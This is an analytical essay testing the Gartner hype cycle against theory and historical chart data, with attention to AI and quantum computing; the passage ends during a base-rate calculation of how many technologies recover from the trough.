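# The Gartner hype cycle applied to AI and quantum computing

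## What the hype cycle is and what it claims

The Gartner hype cycle is a curve that describes how expectations for a new technology change as it matures. Gartner, an American research and advisory company, has published the curve since 1995. It climbs steeply to a peak soon after a technology becomes news, drops into a trough when early products disappoint, then rises slowly and levels off as mainstream companies come to use the technology routinely. Gartner's analysts typically mark dozens of technologies as dots along the curve, and managers consult the chart when deciding what to buy and when.

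The hype cycle's vocabulary has spread well beyond Gartner's clients. Investors and commentators argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) has passed its peak, and whether quantum computing will fall into a trough before it earns any money. These arguments are sound only if technologies tend to follow the curve, and testing that requires knowing exactly what Gartner claims.

### Origins

Howard Fosdick, an independent consultant, drew a similar picture three years before Gartner did. In *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* (1992), written for managers of corporate computing departments, he plotted a technology's usefulness to such departments over its life alongside its publicity. He proposed to measure publicity by counting trade-press articles, conferences, analysts' talks and vendors' advertisements. Publicity peaked first, often by years. His clearest case was DB2, IBM's database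 program, which was announced in 1983, released in 1985, usable by 1987 and dominant in its market by 1990. The press paid it most attention between 1983 and 1985. By the time 6,000 sites depended on it, conference speakers had moved on to newer products. Fosdick described a similar pattern for the operating system UNIX and for expert systems, the AI programs of the 1980s that applied rules drawn from human specialists. *Fortune* magazine had predicted that expert systems would alter commercial computing by 1990, but they ended up as a useful niche tool.

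Fosdick admitted that he could not verify his curves quantitatively. He also claimed less than Gartner later would. In his account, publicity fades while use grows, and it never recovers. He assumed that some technologies fail, since he was writing to help managers identify them.

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, introduced the hype cycle in a 1995 report, *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of blockchain ventures, says she adapted Fosdick's graph, and Fosdick has remarked that Gartner often used the idea without crediting him. Linden and Fenn's *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003) acknowledges him in a single parenthesis. Mark Raskino, who wrote a 2008 book on the subject with Fenn, gave a different but compatible account in an Irish Times interview, *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. He said Fenn noticed that technologies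 would gain media attention, lose it, often vanish, and then reappear a year or two later, which Gerard's account does not mention. She was reading *The Lord of the Rings* when she named the phases.

Fenn's chart has one line where Fosdick's had two, and what that line represents changes partway along. Linden and Fenn wrote that media speculation, which they called "vacuous hype", drives the first rise, while better performance and growing adoption drive the second. Raskino likewise described a fad that grows and fades, joined to an ordinary adoption curve. This makes the late part of the line hard to test. Linden and Fenn called both rises "increasing hype", yet they also wrote that hype typically disappears once a technology is fully mature. A researcher who counts news articles and finds no second rise cannot easily tell whether the model failed or articles were the wrong measure.

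Clients liked the chart, and Gartner turned a single report into an annual series. Out-Law News (2005) reported that the company was issuing 68 hype cycles a year, with 44 technologies and trends on the emerging technologies chart alone. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Dawson, Bishop and Medeiros, 2024), a later edition of the 2003 guide, puts the output at more than 100 charts a year and over 1,500 "innovations". The guide uses that word because a dot on the chart may now stand for a management method or a strategy as well as a machine. A dot never stands for a single product. Raskino explained that Gartner has tracked mobile commerce, for example, but not the iPhone.

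### The five phases

Linden and Fenn attached market signs to each phase, which gives an outsider something to check besides the general shape.

The cycle starts with the Innovation Trigger (Technology Trigger in the older reports), a breakthrough, public demonstration or even press release that draws publicity to a technology. Usable products rarely exist at this stage, though there are laboratory prototypes, as with micro fuel cells in 2003, and perhaps a little early venture capital. As the curve climbs, journalists explain the technology and speculate about its effects, startups raise a first round of venture funding, and the first products go on sale. They are expensive and need a lot of customisation. A Bluetooth headset cost $200 in 2002, when Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside it to eventually cost about $5. A few aggressive companies run pilots.

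At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, the gap between publicity and proven results is widest. Vendors multiply, and most are small firms that use the excitement as marketing. Many companies study the technology, but few act and almost nobody has adopted it. Early investors may look to sell. Customers then push the first products to their limits and find faults, and negative press begins. Linden and Fenn saw web services reach this point in 2002 and biometrics in 2003.

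In the Trough of Disillusionment, some early trials fail publicly, reporters lose interest except for the occasional cautionary tale, and suppliers merge or fail. Venture investors provide second and third rounds of funding in this phase because shares in the surviving firms are cheap. Vendors use what they learned from the failures to improve their products, and some users find a niche where the technology is profitable. Linden and Fenn equate the trough with what the marketing writer Geoffrey Moore calls the "chasm", the gap between a handful of early adopters and the majority of buyers. When a technology begins to recover from the trough, adoption is often well under 5% of the potential market.

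On the Slope of Enlightenment, a wider range of companies learn what the technology is good for. Second- and third-generation products appear, along with tools and working methods to support them. Customers need less help, so services make up a smaller share of each sale. Companies willing to take risks adopt the technology, more moderate ones run pilots, and conservative ones stay wary.

The Plateau of Productivity begins when about 30% of the target audience has adopted or is adopting the technology. Linden and Fenn chose that point because adoption is growing fastest then. The plateau is higher for technologies that suit everyone than for those that suit only a niche. In a later list of market signs, which the Kentucky Department of Education reproduces, the threshold is 20 to 30%. Gartner defines the phases on its website in similar terms but without percentages, so a test of the model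 should use the older figures.

Those figures are stricter than casual use of the curve suggests. There should be almost no users at the peak, and fewer than 5% of potential users should have adopted the technology by the bottom of the trough. A technology that millions already rely on while excitement is still rising does not fit, which makes generative AI (models that produce text, images, code or other content) difficult to place on the curve. Linden and Fenn noted that instant messaging, text messages and peer-to-peer file exchange all took off before or during their peak of hype. They called these extreme "fast-runner" technologies and conceded that they are difficult to detect in advance.

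### Axes, speeds and special cases

Neither axis of the chart has numbers on it, and Gartner has renamed both. In 2003 the vertical axis was visibility and the horizontal axis was maturity. Raskino recalled that Gartner decided visibility was only a symptom of what it wanted to plot, which was people's belief in the future value of the technology. The vertical axis is now labelled expectations, and Dawson and colleagues give the horizontal one as time. Time and maturity differ, since a technology can age for a decade without improving much. The vertical scale also differs between technologies, so two dots at the same height may not have equal publicity. Linden and Fenn noted that mesh networking, of interest mainly to network operators, might get less attention at its peak than a consumer technology such as video on demand gets at the same point.

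All technologies are plotted on the same curve, so a dot's position doesn't show how fast that technology is moving. Analysts therefore label each dot with an estimated time to plateau, in bands from less than two years to more than ten. Neighbouring dots can have very different labels.

Linden and Fenn distinguished three speeds at which technologies move through the hype cycle. "Fast-track" technologies take two to four years by skipping the peak and the trough. They tend to be valuable and simple to use, run on existing infrastructure, have several strong vendors and pass quickly from consumers to companies. "Normal" technologies, which face few obstacles, take five to eight years. "Long-fuse" technologies take one or two decades, as e-mail and the Internet did. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, took 10 to 15 years to move from research groups into ordinary use,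 partly because programmers had to learn new skills.

In 2003, Linden and Fenn listed both AI and quantum computing as examples of long-fuse technologies. They cited AI because a science-fiction-style fascination with it ran far ahead of its real capabilities, and quantum computing because it is inherently complex and requires advances in basic science and engineering. Other technologies were slow because they depended on regulation, new infrastructure, scarce skills or a new business model. Two technologies in the same speed class may therefore be late by different amounts, and an event that speeds up one may not speed up the other.

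Gartner's statements about duration also conflict. Gartner says on the page advertising its *Hype Cycle for Deep Technologies, 2024* (2024) that an innovation often takes three to five years to move through the cycle. Raskino gave a range of 10 to 30 years, citing customer relationship management, which spent about 20 years in the cycle before leaving it around 2005. Some of the gap may come from different starting points, as a technology can exist for years before Gartner charts it. Still, a range of 2 to 30 years rules out very little unless an analyst commits to a speed class beforehand.

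Linden and Fenn also listed technologies that leave the standard path. "Phoenix" technologies go through repeated rounds of enthusiasm and disappointment. Their examples were AI, intelligent agents, collaboration software and biometrics. These technologies usually progress extremely slowly and have unsolved problems of method, and an outside event such as a terrorist attack or a disease outbreak can revive interest in them. "Ghost" technologies basically work, but too few people want them, and they stay in the trough until they become obsolete or reappear inside other products. Embedded technologies disappear as a category because vendors build their function into something else, as happened with push technology, which sends users information they haven't requested. Extinct technologies lose to a competitor before they reach the plateau, as analog high-definition television lost to digital.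 A technology may also shrink to a niche, as Linden and Fenn said in 2003 of expert systems, virtual reality and fuzzy logic.

These categories make the model more realistic but somewhat less useful as a forecast, because nobody can say with confidence whether a technology in the trough is a ghost, a phoenix or a normal technology in temporary decline. Linden and Fenn, for example, listed video on demand as a ghost, but streaming services later made it an ordinary way to watch television. Raskino observed that a technology sometimes emerges from the trough under a new name, and gave the example of "application service provider", which came back as "software as a service". Anyone scoring old charts has to decide whether to count such a case as one recovery or as a failure followed by a success.

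### How analysts place a technology

Gartner's analysts place a technology on the curve by consensus, not by formula, based on how much hype surrounds it and how mature it is. Linden and Fenn explained that hype matters more in the early phases because there is much uncertainty and little else to go on. It matters less later, as analysts learn more about performance and adoption. Raskino named stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries as some of the inputs. Linden and Fenn gave no weights for any of these factors.

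A technology could in principle move from the trough to the slope with no change in its publicity, simply because analysts had begun to look at its sales instead. Analysts also place each technology on a curve whose shape they have already accepted, so if its press coverage slips, the natural place for its dot is just past the peak. When a dot moves from peak to trough over several yearly charts, the movement reflects both what happened to the technology and how analysts apply the model. Separating the two requires independent counts of news, investment and users.

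One technology can also sit at different points on different charts. In 2003 Linden and Fenn suggested that speech recognition might be on the slope in call centres and still in the trough on office computers. A technology can also look more mature to software developers than to the people who later run the systems, because a company may know how to build something before it knows how to manage it. Where AI sits on the hype cycle therefore depends on the year, the chart, and which part of AI the analysts plotted.

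### Gartner's caveats and its business

Gartner has described the pattern in stronger and weaker terms. In 2003 Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies would "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, because people are the constant, not the technology. But they promised only that people would eventually understand the technology's role, even if it had hardly any. In a later summary, which appears on a cartoonist's page about the model (Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022), Fenn went further and described a backlash that lasts "until somebody gets it right, often Apple", followed by mass adoption. Dawson and colleagues list among their key findings that most innovations pass through disillusionment to mainstream adoption and productivity.

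Other statements from Gartner suggest otherwise. On its page about the deep-technologies chart, the company says that some innovations "fall off along the way". The speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* said only that a technology "might actually reach" the plateau, and Raskino put the share that does at about 40%, which is hard to reconcile with "most". Gerard, who objects that the curve presumes recovery just when there is no evidence for it, points out that the 2018 edition of Gartner's guide has a label for innovations that will be "obsolete before plateau". Gartner also states at the foot of its web pages that its publications consist of opinions, which readers should not construe as statements of fact, although the same page calls the hype cycle "an objective map".

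Linden and Fenn's advice on using the curve is more cautious than the curve itself. They told companies not to adopt a technology because others are excited about it, and not to dismiss one because it has disappointed. They called the hype cycle a useful educational tool, but to decide which technologies to prioritize they recommended other methods, such as scorecards that rate opportunities against each other. This advice would be sensible even if half the technologies in the trough never recovered.

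Gartner also earns money from the uncertainty that the charts address. Fosdick, an industry analyst, wrote in 1992 that organisers paid him well to speak on the latest trends, while a talk on a mature product such as DB2 was not financially viable. Gartner's *2025 Annual Report* shows revenue of $6.5 billion, of which $5.1 billion came from Insights, the research and advice that clients subscribe to. Technology vendors accounted for a little under a quarter of contract value, according to Gartner's shareholder letter reviewing 2024. So some of the firms whose technologies appear on the charts are also Gartner's customers. Gartner (2024) advises vendors' product marketers to use hype cycles when planning how to bring products to market.

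Gartner's *Ombuds FAQs* describe safeguards that include peer review of every publication and a ban on analysts owning stock in companies they cover. They also state that vendors cannot buy influence over coverage, although vendors do buy research, exhibition space at conferences and the right to circulate Gartner's reports. These rules guard against favouring one vendor over another, but Gartner still has an interest in the model itself and in a steady supply of technologies that clients need help to understand. In its annual report, Gartner tells shareholders that AI "creates a long-term growth runway". None of this shows that any particular technology is in the wrong place on the curve, but it is a reason to give more weight to evidence that other people collected. The full charts are in any case available only to Gartner's paying clients.

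### Four claims to test

People who cite the hype cycle usually rely on one part of it at a time. The model contains at least four separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

1. Order: a technology goes through the trigger, peak, trough, slope and plateau in that sequence. A technology that reaches wide use without a peak or a trough counts against this claim, and so does one that peaks and crashes several times.
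2. Recovery: a technology that has fallen into the trough will usually climb out of it.
3. Timing: the position of a technology on the curve, together with its speed class or its label, tells an observer roughly how many years remain before the plateau.
4. Wide adoption: most of the technologies that Gartner charts end up in mainstream use, which by the 2003 definition starts at about 30% of the target audience.

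Linden and Fenn's own examples show that a technology can fit one of the claims without fitting another. Text messaging reached wide adoption without following the predicted order. Expert systems followed the predicted rise and fall but recovered only as far as a niche. Linden and Fenn also weaken the adoption claim by allowing the target audience to change along the way. If analysts may redefine the audience as the few who turned out to want the product, almost any surviving technology can reach 30% adoption.

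Forecasts about quantum computing rely on different claims in the hype cycle. Someone who predicts a "quantum winter", a sharp fall in funding, is relying on the order of the phases. An investor who plans to hold on through such a fall is also assuming that recovery is common. Anyone who names a year in which quantum computers will be profitable is making a claim about timing, on which Gartner's public statements are least consistent.

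### What counts as AI and what a quantum computer is

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition covers the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s as well as machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. Generative AI is a form of machine learning, as are most of today's AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. "AI" has therefore meant quite different techniques in different decades, and a rise, fall and return of AI may involve more than one technology.

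A quantum computer calculates with qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of both until someone measures it. Quantum algorithms make wrong answers cancel out and right ones reinforce each other. Researchers hope to use quantum computers to simulate molecules for drug design and, as NIST's *Quantum Computing Explained* notes, to break the encryption that protects private information online. A physical qubit is one piece of hardware, such as a single atom held in place by lasers; NSF's *Quantum computing* describes a 2025 array of 6,100 of them. Physical qubits are prone to error, so engineers spread the information of one logical qubit over many physical ones. As IEEE's *Quantum Computing* explains, the machine can then detect and correct individual errors without measuring the protected information. A fault-tolerant quantum computer does this well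 enough to run long calculations reliably. A separate milestone, quantum advantage, is reached when a quantum computer does some task better than the best known classical method, even if the task has no practical use.

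## Theory: why expectations might rise, fall and recover

The standard theory of the hype cycle treats it as the sum of two separate curves, one for the early fad and one for the later growth. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, analysed the model as a combination of two older theories, one about waves of expectation and one about the S-shaped growth of a technology's performance.

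### Two curves on one axis

*Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025), a study of a neglected period in AI research, describes how two curves combine to form the hype cycle. Expectations follow a bell-shaped curve. They rise as enthusiasm spreads from person to person and people overestimate what the technology can do, then collapse when its limits become obvious. Maturity follows an S-curve. Early investment brings little improvement because nobody understands the technology well. Progress then speeds up as knowledge accumulates, and levels off as the technology nears its inherent limits. Adding the heights of the two curves at each date gives a line with a peak, a dip and a plateau.

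On this account, the trough is the period after the excitement has gone and before the technology works well. Disappointment does not cause the recovery, which happens only if the technology improves.

The attention and maturity curves measure different things. Attention might be measured in articles per month, and maturity in processing speed or the percentage of buyers who have adopted the technology. The two can't be meaningfully added until someone decides how many articles count as much as one percentage point of adoption, and that decision determines the plateau's height relative to the peak.

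Gartner's change of label in 2009, from "visibility" to "expectations", does not solve this problem. According to the company's explanation in CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, one reason for the change was that a technology in the trough can still be highly visible through bad press. The new label suits the early peak better, but maturity is not an expectation, so adding the two curves is as odd as before. Raskino's reading of the whole line as belief in the technology's future value would be more coherent. The late rise would then happen because people saw the technology work and revised their beliefs upwards. This theory is reasonable, but it needs an account of how people learn, which adding two curves does not provide. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen acknowledge that researchers have only "sketchily articulated" how the curves interact, and that firms and investors therefore get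 little guidance on when to enter or leave.

### A model built from papers and patents

Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, tried to derive the hype cycle's shape from simpler assumptions. They considered only technologies that arise from a scientific discovery, and measured scientific interest by papers and technological interest by patents.

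Their starting point is C(t), the total number of papers that scientists have published in a field by time t. They assume that it grows as a population does when food is limited, almost exponentially at first and then ever more slowly towards a ceiling:

C(t) = k / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here k is the ceiling, r sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the date when the total reaches half of k. The number of papers per year is the slope of this curve, N(t) = dC/dt. Plotted over time, N(t) is bell-shaped and peaks at t₀.

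Campani and Vaglio then assume that inventors draw on all the knowledge scientists have accumulated, not just on this year's papers. Patents per year are therefore proportional to C, after a delay t*:

P(t) = p · C(t − t*)

This is an S-curve. The hype curve is the sum H(t) = N(t) + P(t). A single equation about papers produces both the early peak and the later plateau.

Adding the curves for papers and patents requires a common scale. Campani and Vaglio concede that nobody can compare the curves' heights directly, and they follow Gartner's picture in setting the maximum for papers to 1 and for patents to 0.5. If patents start long after papers, the combined curve has a trough between the two. With no delay, it falls from its peak straight to the plateau.

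They compared the model with data on organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), which manufacturers use in displays. Two databases held 8,179 and 8,955 papers with the term in their titles, and three patent databases each held between about 19,600 and 23,000 patents. Research took off in 1990 and patenting in 1995. When they chose parameters to match the data, papers rose to a peak and patents levelled off, roughly as the equations require. But the combined curve lacked the dip, the hype cycle's most distinctive feature, because the delay was too short. This is the only test they present in detail, but they report similar results for several other materials, including the carbon molecule C60 and the superconductor magnesium diboride, with delays of four to six years. Carbon nanotubes and graphene were still too new to show a full curve.

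The model also leaves out disillusionment. Papers become rarer because a field runs out of new results. Campani and Vaglio assume recovery, since they consider only discoveries that lead to a useful technology. They defend the link between patents and accumulated papers partly by noting that it reproduces Gartner's curve, so the model's resemblance to that curve is not independent evidence for it. They projected that OLED papers would fall to less than half their peak rate by 2020, but called any projection much beyond that meaningless because patents would eventually decline as well.

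### Disillusionment as a delay

Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, reintroduced disappointment but left out the technology's maturity. They treated opinion as a queue to explain how a crowd could become steadily more enthusiastic and then abruptly change its mind.

1. Pieces of favourable information enter a public pool at an average rate λ. The more the pool contains, the keener potential adopters are.
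2. Experts examine the pieces one at a time, always taking the one that has waited longest. They work at an average rate μ, which is higher than λ.
3. A piece that has waited less than a critical time T is still enthusiastic, and the expert puts it back as if it were new. A piece that has waited longer than T has turned sceptical, and the expert discards it.

The critical time represents how long people need to discover a technology's flaws. At first the pool is small and waits are short, so every piece goes back and the pool grows at rate λ. As it grows, waits lengthen and some pieces turn sceptical while still in the queue. Enthusiasm keeps building because the experts have not yet reached these pieces. When they do, they discard one piece after another and the pool shrinks at rate μ − λ. Hashemi and colleagues compare this to a Pythagorean cup, which fills normally until the liquid reaches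 the top of a hidden siphon and then empties.

When T is large, the result is a saw-tooth. The pool loses μT pieces from peak to trough, and the length of the whole episode is also proportional to T. Suppose one piece arrives per day, experts can examine two per day and flaws take 100 days to emerge. The pool then loses 200 pieces over 200 days. If flaws take twice as long to emerge, both figures double.

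This is a plausible mechanism for a peak and a crash, and it requires only that people learn slowly, not that they be foolish or dishonest. But Hashemi and colleagues did not fit it to any technology, and an observer would struggle to know T before the crash. The model also does not produce the slope or the plateau. The queue equations they adapted generate endless booms and crashes, and they used a single cycle to represent the hype. If the model kept running, its output would look more like what Linden and Fenn called a phoenix technology than like the standard curve.

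Hashemi and colleagues contrast their work with a 2017 model by Silvestrini and others, who did estimate all their parameters from data. They say that model can fit any existing hype pattern, though it does not address where hype comes from. A model that flexible can summarise a history, but a good fit is weak evidence that the next technology will behave the same way. Hashemi and colleagues also cite a stock-market model by Harras and Sornette in which bubbles start from a random run of good news that traders then magnify. If technology hype starts similarly, the date and height of a peak may depend a lot on chance.

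An investor might settle for noticing quickly that the peak has passed. Hashemi and colleagues treat this as the standard statistical problem of detecting a drop in the average growth of a noisy series. An investor who waits for clearer evidence is less likely to sell too early on a false alarm, but will sell later after the peak. When false alarms are already rare, the average delay grows with the logarithm of the time between them. Making them ten times rarer adds about 2.3 units of delay, and the units are longer when the data are noisier. So even in this simplified world, the warning comes after the peak and doesn't show how long the trough will last.

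### Promises that bring in money

Both models leave out the role of expectations in attracting funding. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that many ventures in science and technology depend on promises for their momentum, particularly before anyone has shown that the technology is useful. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, defined expectations as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities" (quoted by Hashemi and colleagues). The words "real time" are important because a statement about 2040 affects what people fund today, whether or not it turns out to be true.

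Van Lente (2012), in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, described technological development as full of expectations, most of them informal. They make a project look legitimate and help people decide what to work on. They also let firms, funders and laboratories coordinate before a product exists.

Promises also create obligations. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a "promises-requirement" cycle. Researchers offer a vague picture of a possible future, and supporters turn it into more specific functions that the technology should perform. These requirements then justify a funded project, which has some protection while the work goes on. The gap between promise and performance may narrow after several rounds, but it does not always. The promise of nanotechnology, for example, brought existing research in materials physics, chemistry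 and biochemistry under one name, which some of the scientists involved found limiting as well as helpful.

Borup and Konrad also describe cycles of hype and disappointment, in which expectations more or less suddenly lose their power to motivate and coordinate people. They give information technology and biotechnology as examples. Expectations may grow again, in almost the same form or a revised one, and may collapse several times in the same field. Unlike Gartner, they don't describe a final plateau.

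Pressure to deliver on bold claims can make the eventual correction worse. Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon (2023), in *Technology hypes*, point out that this pressure can stop organisations from acknowledging or sharing inconvenient facts. In the queue model, concealment lengthens T, so the peak is higher and the fall larger.

If this research is right, the attention and maturity curves are not independent. Money raised near the peak can pay for engineering that later lifts the maturity curve and brings the plateau closer. But a collapse can disperse researchers and delay the plateau. Neither effect has a fixed size, and which one is larger probably varies by field. Attention also goes to technologies that make good stories. Fleck, Webster and Williams observed in 1990 that industrial robots had dominated public debate, while programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run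 factory equipment, got far less notice despite arguably mattering more.

Gartner's chart is itself part of this process. Bareis and colleagues cite the sociologist Arie Rip, who called the hype cycle a "folk theory", and object that people use its scientific appearance to lend authority to claims about the future. Investors who expect a trough may withdraw their money and cause one. The chart's prediction would then be correct, but it would not be evidence about the technology.

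### A worked example

Suppose, in the hype cycle's favour, that none of these complications exist. Attention and maturity do not affect each other, they share a scale, and someone can measure their sum exactly. The following formula is an illustration with invented numbers, not a fit to any technology:

V(t) = H · exp(−(t − a)² / 2s²) + M / (1 + exp(−k(t − b)))

The first term is a burst of attention with height H = 1, centred on year a = 3, with a width of s = 1.5 years. The second is a maturity curve that levels off at M = 0.6 and rises at a speed set by k = 1. The remaining parameter, b, is the year in which the technology is halfway to maturity. The table's columns differ only in b, except for the last column, where the technology never matures.

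| Year | b = 3 | b = 6 | b = 20 | Never matures (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 26 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

With b = 6 the formula produces Gartner's curve. It peaks near 1.03, dips to about 0.43 shortly after year 6 and levels off at 0.6. With b = 3 there is no visible trough, because the technology matures while people are still excited about it. This resembles Linden and Fenn's explanation that fast-track technologies improve in performance early. However, they say such technologies also skip the peak. With b = 20 attention stays near zero from about year 8 to year 16, long enough for most observers to conclude that the technology has failed.

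The earlier objection was right about how much the choice of scale matters. If b stays at 6 but the maturity curve is seven times as tall, which could be just a change of units, the line rises to its plateau without a peak or trough.

At the height of the excitement in year 3, the curve is at 1.03 if the technology is three years from the midpoint of its development and at 1.00 if it is seventeen years away. Ordinary fluctuations in news coverage would hide that difference from a forecaster. Waiting for the trough helps to rule out an early recovery, but the curves for the technology that matures late and the one that never matures are identical to two decimal places until year 15.

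The shape of the curve therefore depends on when the technology matures, so forecasters cannot use the curve to predict that date. They have to estimate it from other evidence, such as engineering progress, costs or early sales. Gartner's analysts implicitly accept this when they label each dot with a time to plateau.

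## Evidence from three decades of Gartner's own charts

Gartner's old charts allow a direct test of the hype cycle. If the model is right, a technology's dot should move through the phases in order from one year's chart to the next, at about the pace its label gives. WHYY's *Believe the hype*, a radio report from the mid-2010s, put the price of the full report at $7,500, but a one-page version was free online. Even so, only a few people have tracked technologies across the charts.

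### Tracing dots across the years

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, found no useful study of the charts' record, so he did one himself. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), he compared all seventeen emerging technologies charts from 2000 to 2016 and also looked at the original 1995 chart. More than 200 technologies appeared on them. Over 50 appeared in only one year, and few moved through the phases as predicted. The charts also missed some important technologies and included others only after they had begun to spread. Icon Ventures wrote in its introduction to the article that Gartner's predictions had not held up that well.

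Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", as reprinted in the blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. He thought the model owed its reputation to faulty memory, because people are surrounded by technologies that succeeded, forget the ones that failed, and remember their old predictions as better than they were.

Technologies also matured faster or slower than Gartner predicted. Gartner's 1995 chart had speech recognition close to maturity. Mullany, quoted in *Technology adoption swerve* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion of his article, thought it had matured only two decades later, with deep learning. His standard was recognition as good as a person's, which is stricter than Gartner's 30% adoption. But software of the mid-1990s still required users to pause between words. In 2003 Linden and Fenn suggested that speech recognition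 on office computers might be in the trough, an earlier stage than in 1995, and at the time of WHYY's report speech recognition was alone on the plateau. Quantum computing hardly moved. Gartner thought in 2000 that it was more than a decade away, and Mullany, in an extract on Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job*, thought it probably still was in 2016. Tablet computers, by contrast, matured much sooner than the chart had predicted.

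Mullany judged for himself how each technology had turned out, and some MetaFilter readers disagreed. They objected that he had rated HTML5, a standard for building web pages, as only a minor success, and had left podcasting at an early stage. One complained that he was "not tracking the technology, just the buzzwords". Another pointed out that mesh networking, which he had treated as a disappointment, was by then carrying data from 64 million electricity and gas meters.

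These comments come from anonymous readers, but the mesh networking example is a good one. The technology reached wide use in a product that nobody had been excited about. Counting it as a success would raise the adoption rate in Mullany's sample, but it would give little support to the predicted order of phases, since the meters spread without any public revival of interest in mesh networks.

### How many complete the path

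*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) extended Mullany's work, using Gartner's data and some new calculations. Share prices of AI firms had just fallen, and some commentators were treating the fall as a normal stage on the way to success. The article estimated that "maybe a fifth" of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement, then despondency, then widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

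Their examples of the full path were railways and the Internet. British investors lost money in the railway crash of the 19th century, but the companies used the capital they had raised to build the track. The crash of 2000 brought down 135 large dotcom companies, but the fibre-optic cables that telecoms firms had paid for became the basis of today's Internet. Both booms left infrastructure that later users needed, which may be why both technologies recovered. According to The Economist, cloud computing, solar power and social media came into wide use without a crash. Web3 (a proposed version of the web built on blockchains), home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes all went through a period of euphoria and had not recovered.

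The magazine did not publish its list of technologies, the number it traced or its definition of widespread adoption, so nobody can reproduce its figures. It also quoted Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who called the underlying material "vibe-based data" and doubted that anyone could say much that was definitive about it.

Cloud computing shows that whether a technology fits the hype cycle can depend on how researchers code it. The Economist counted it as a technology with "no euphoria and no bust". But when WHYY interviewed Gartner's Hung LeHong, Gartner had cloud computing moving through the trough, and LeHong spoke of "negative hype" in the market. Researchers would call cloud computing a success either way, but one who trusts the charts would count it as a completed cycle, while one who looks at sales would count it as an exception.

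Such differences probably explain why Mullany found so few technologies that behaved as predicted, while The Economist found that a fifth did. Mullany checked whether Gartner had spotted a technology early and moved its dot correctly. A technology could fail that test because analysts dropped it from the chart, even if its history had a peak, a trough and a recovery.

Academic studies have been narrower. Steinert and Leifer compared Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009 and examined how Gartner had treated the 46 technologies on them. For tidal power, photovoltaic generation and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it, they checked the placements against counts of news articles and online searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and recommended that Gartner adopt a mathematical model so that its analysts could place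 technologies by measurement. Seven annual charts are enough to show whether Gartner applies its method consistently, but they cover too short a period to show how many slow technologies eventually recover.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found "incongruences". They suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

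In *Picking the ICT technology winners*, Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen (2020) analysed 151 technologies using Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017. They calculated six indices from the charts and ranked the technologies, with augmented reality first, human augmentation second and quantum computing third. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites this analysis as showing that most technologies pass through all five stages before they win wide acceptance, but the 2020 abstract gives no figure for how many completed the cycle. Ten years of charts could hardly show that most of them had if a cycle lasts 10 to 30 years, as Raskino told The Irish Times. Nor can a high rank mean that a technology has reached the plateau, since quantum computing was nowhere near mainstream use in 2017.

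### Working out the base rate

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases. The Economist's two estimates together imply a third that the magazine did not print, the share of all technologies that enter the trough. Call that share E. If 40% of the technologies in the trough recover, and 20% of all technologies complete the full path, then:

E × 0.40 = 0.20, so E = 0.50

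Out of 100 technologies, 50 enter the trough. Of these, 20 recover and reach wide adoption, and 30 do not. The other 50 either succeed directly, as cloud computing did by the magazine's account, or fade before many people have tried them.

The two estimates don't show how many of those 50 succeed. If all of them fail, only 20 of the 100 technologies reach wide adoption, and if all of them succeed, 70 do. Raskino's estimate that about 40% of technologies reach the plateau falls within this range. If his figure and the magazine's apply to the same technologies, then about half of the successful ones, 20 of 40, followed the hype cycle.

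The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Both of the magazine's figures refer to the same set of technologies.
- Every technology that recovers from the trough had a peak beforehand and reaches wide adoption afterwards. If some recover only as far as a niche, as expert systems did, more than half of all technologies must have entered the trough.
- The figures are accurate, although "maybe a fifth" and "six in ten" are obviously rounded. With 15% completing the path and 45% recovering, a third of technologies enter the trough. With 25% and 35%, about 71% do.
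- Every technology has had time to finish.

The last assumption is the least realistic. The Economist itself acknowledged that some of the crashed technologies might not have recovered yet. Suppose 10 of the 50 technologies in the trough fell into it recently, and it is too early to know whether they will recover. The recovery rate among the rest is then 20 out of 40, or half. A count that stops in 2024 will also record some slow-developing technologies as failures too early.

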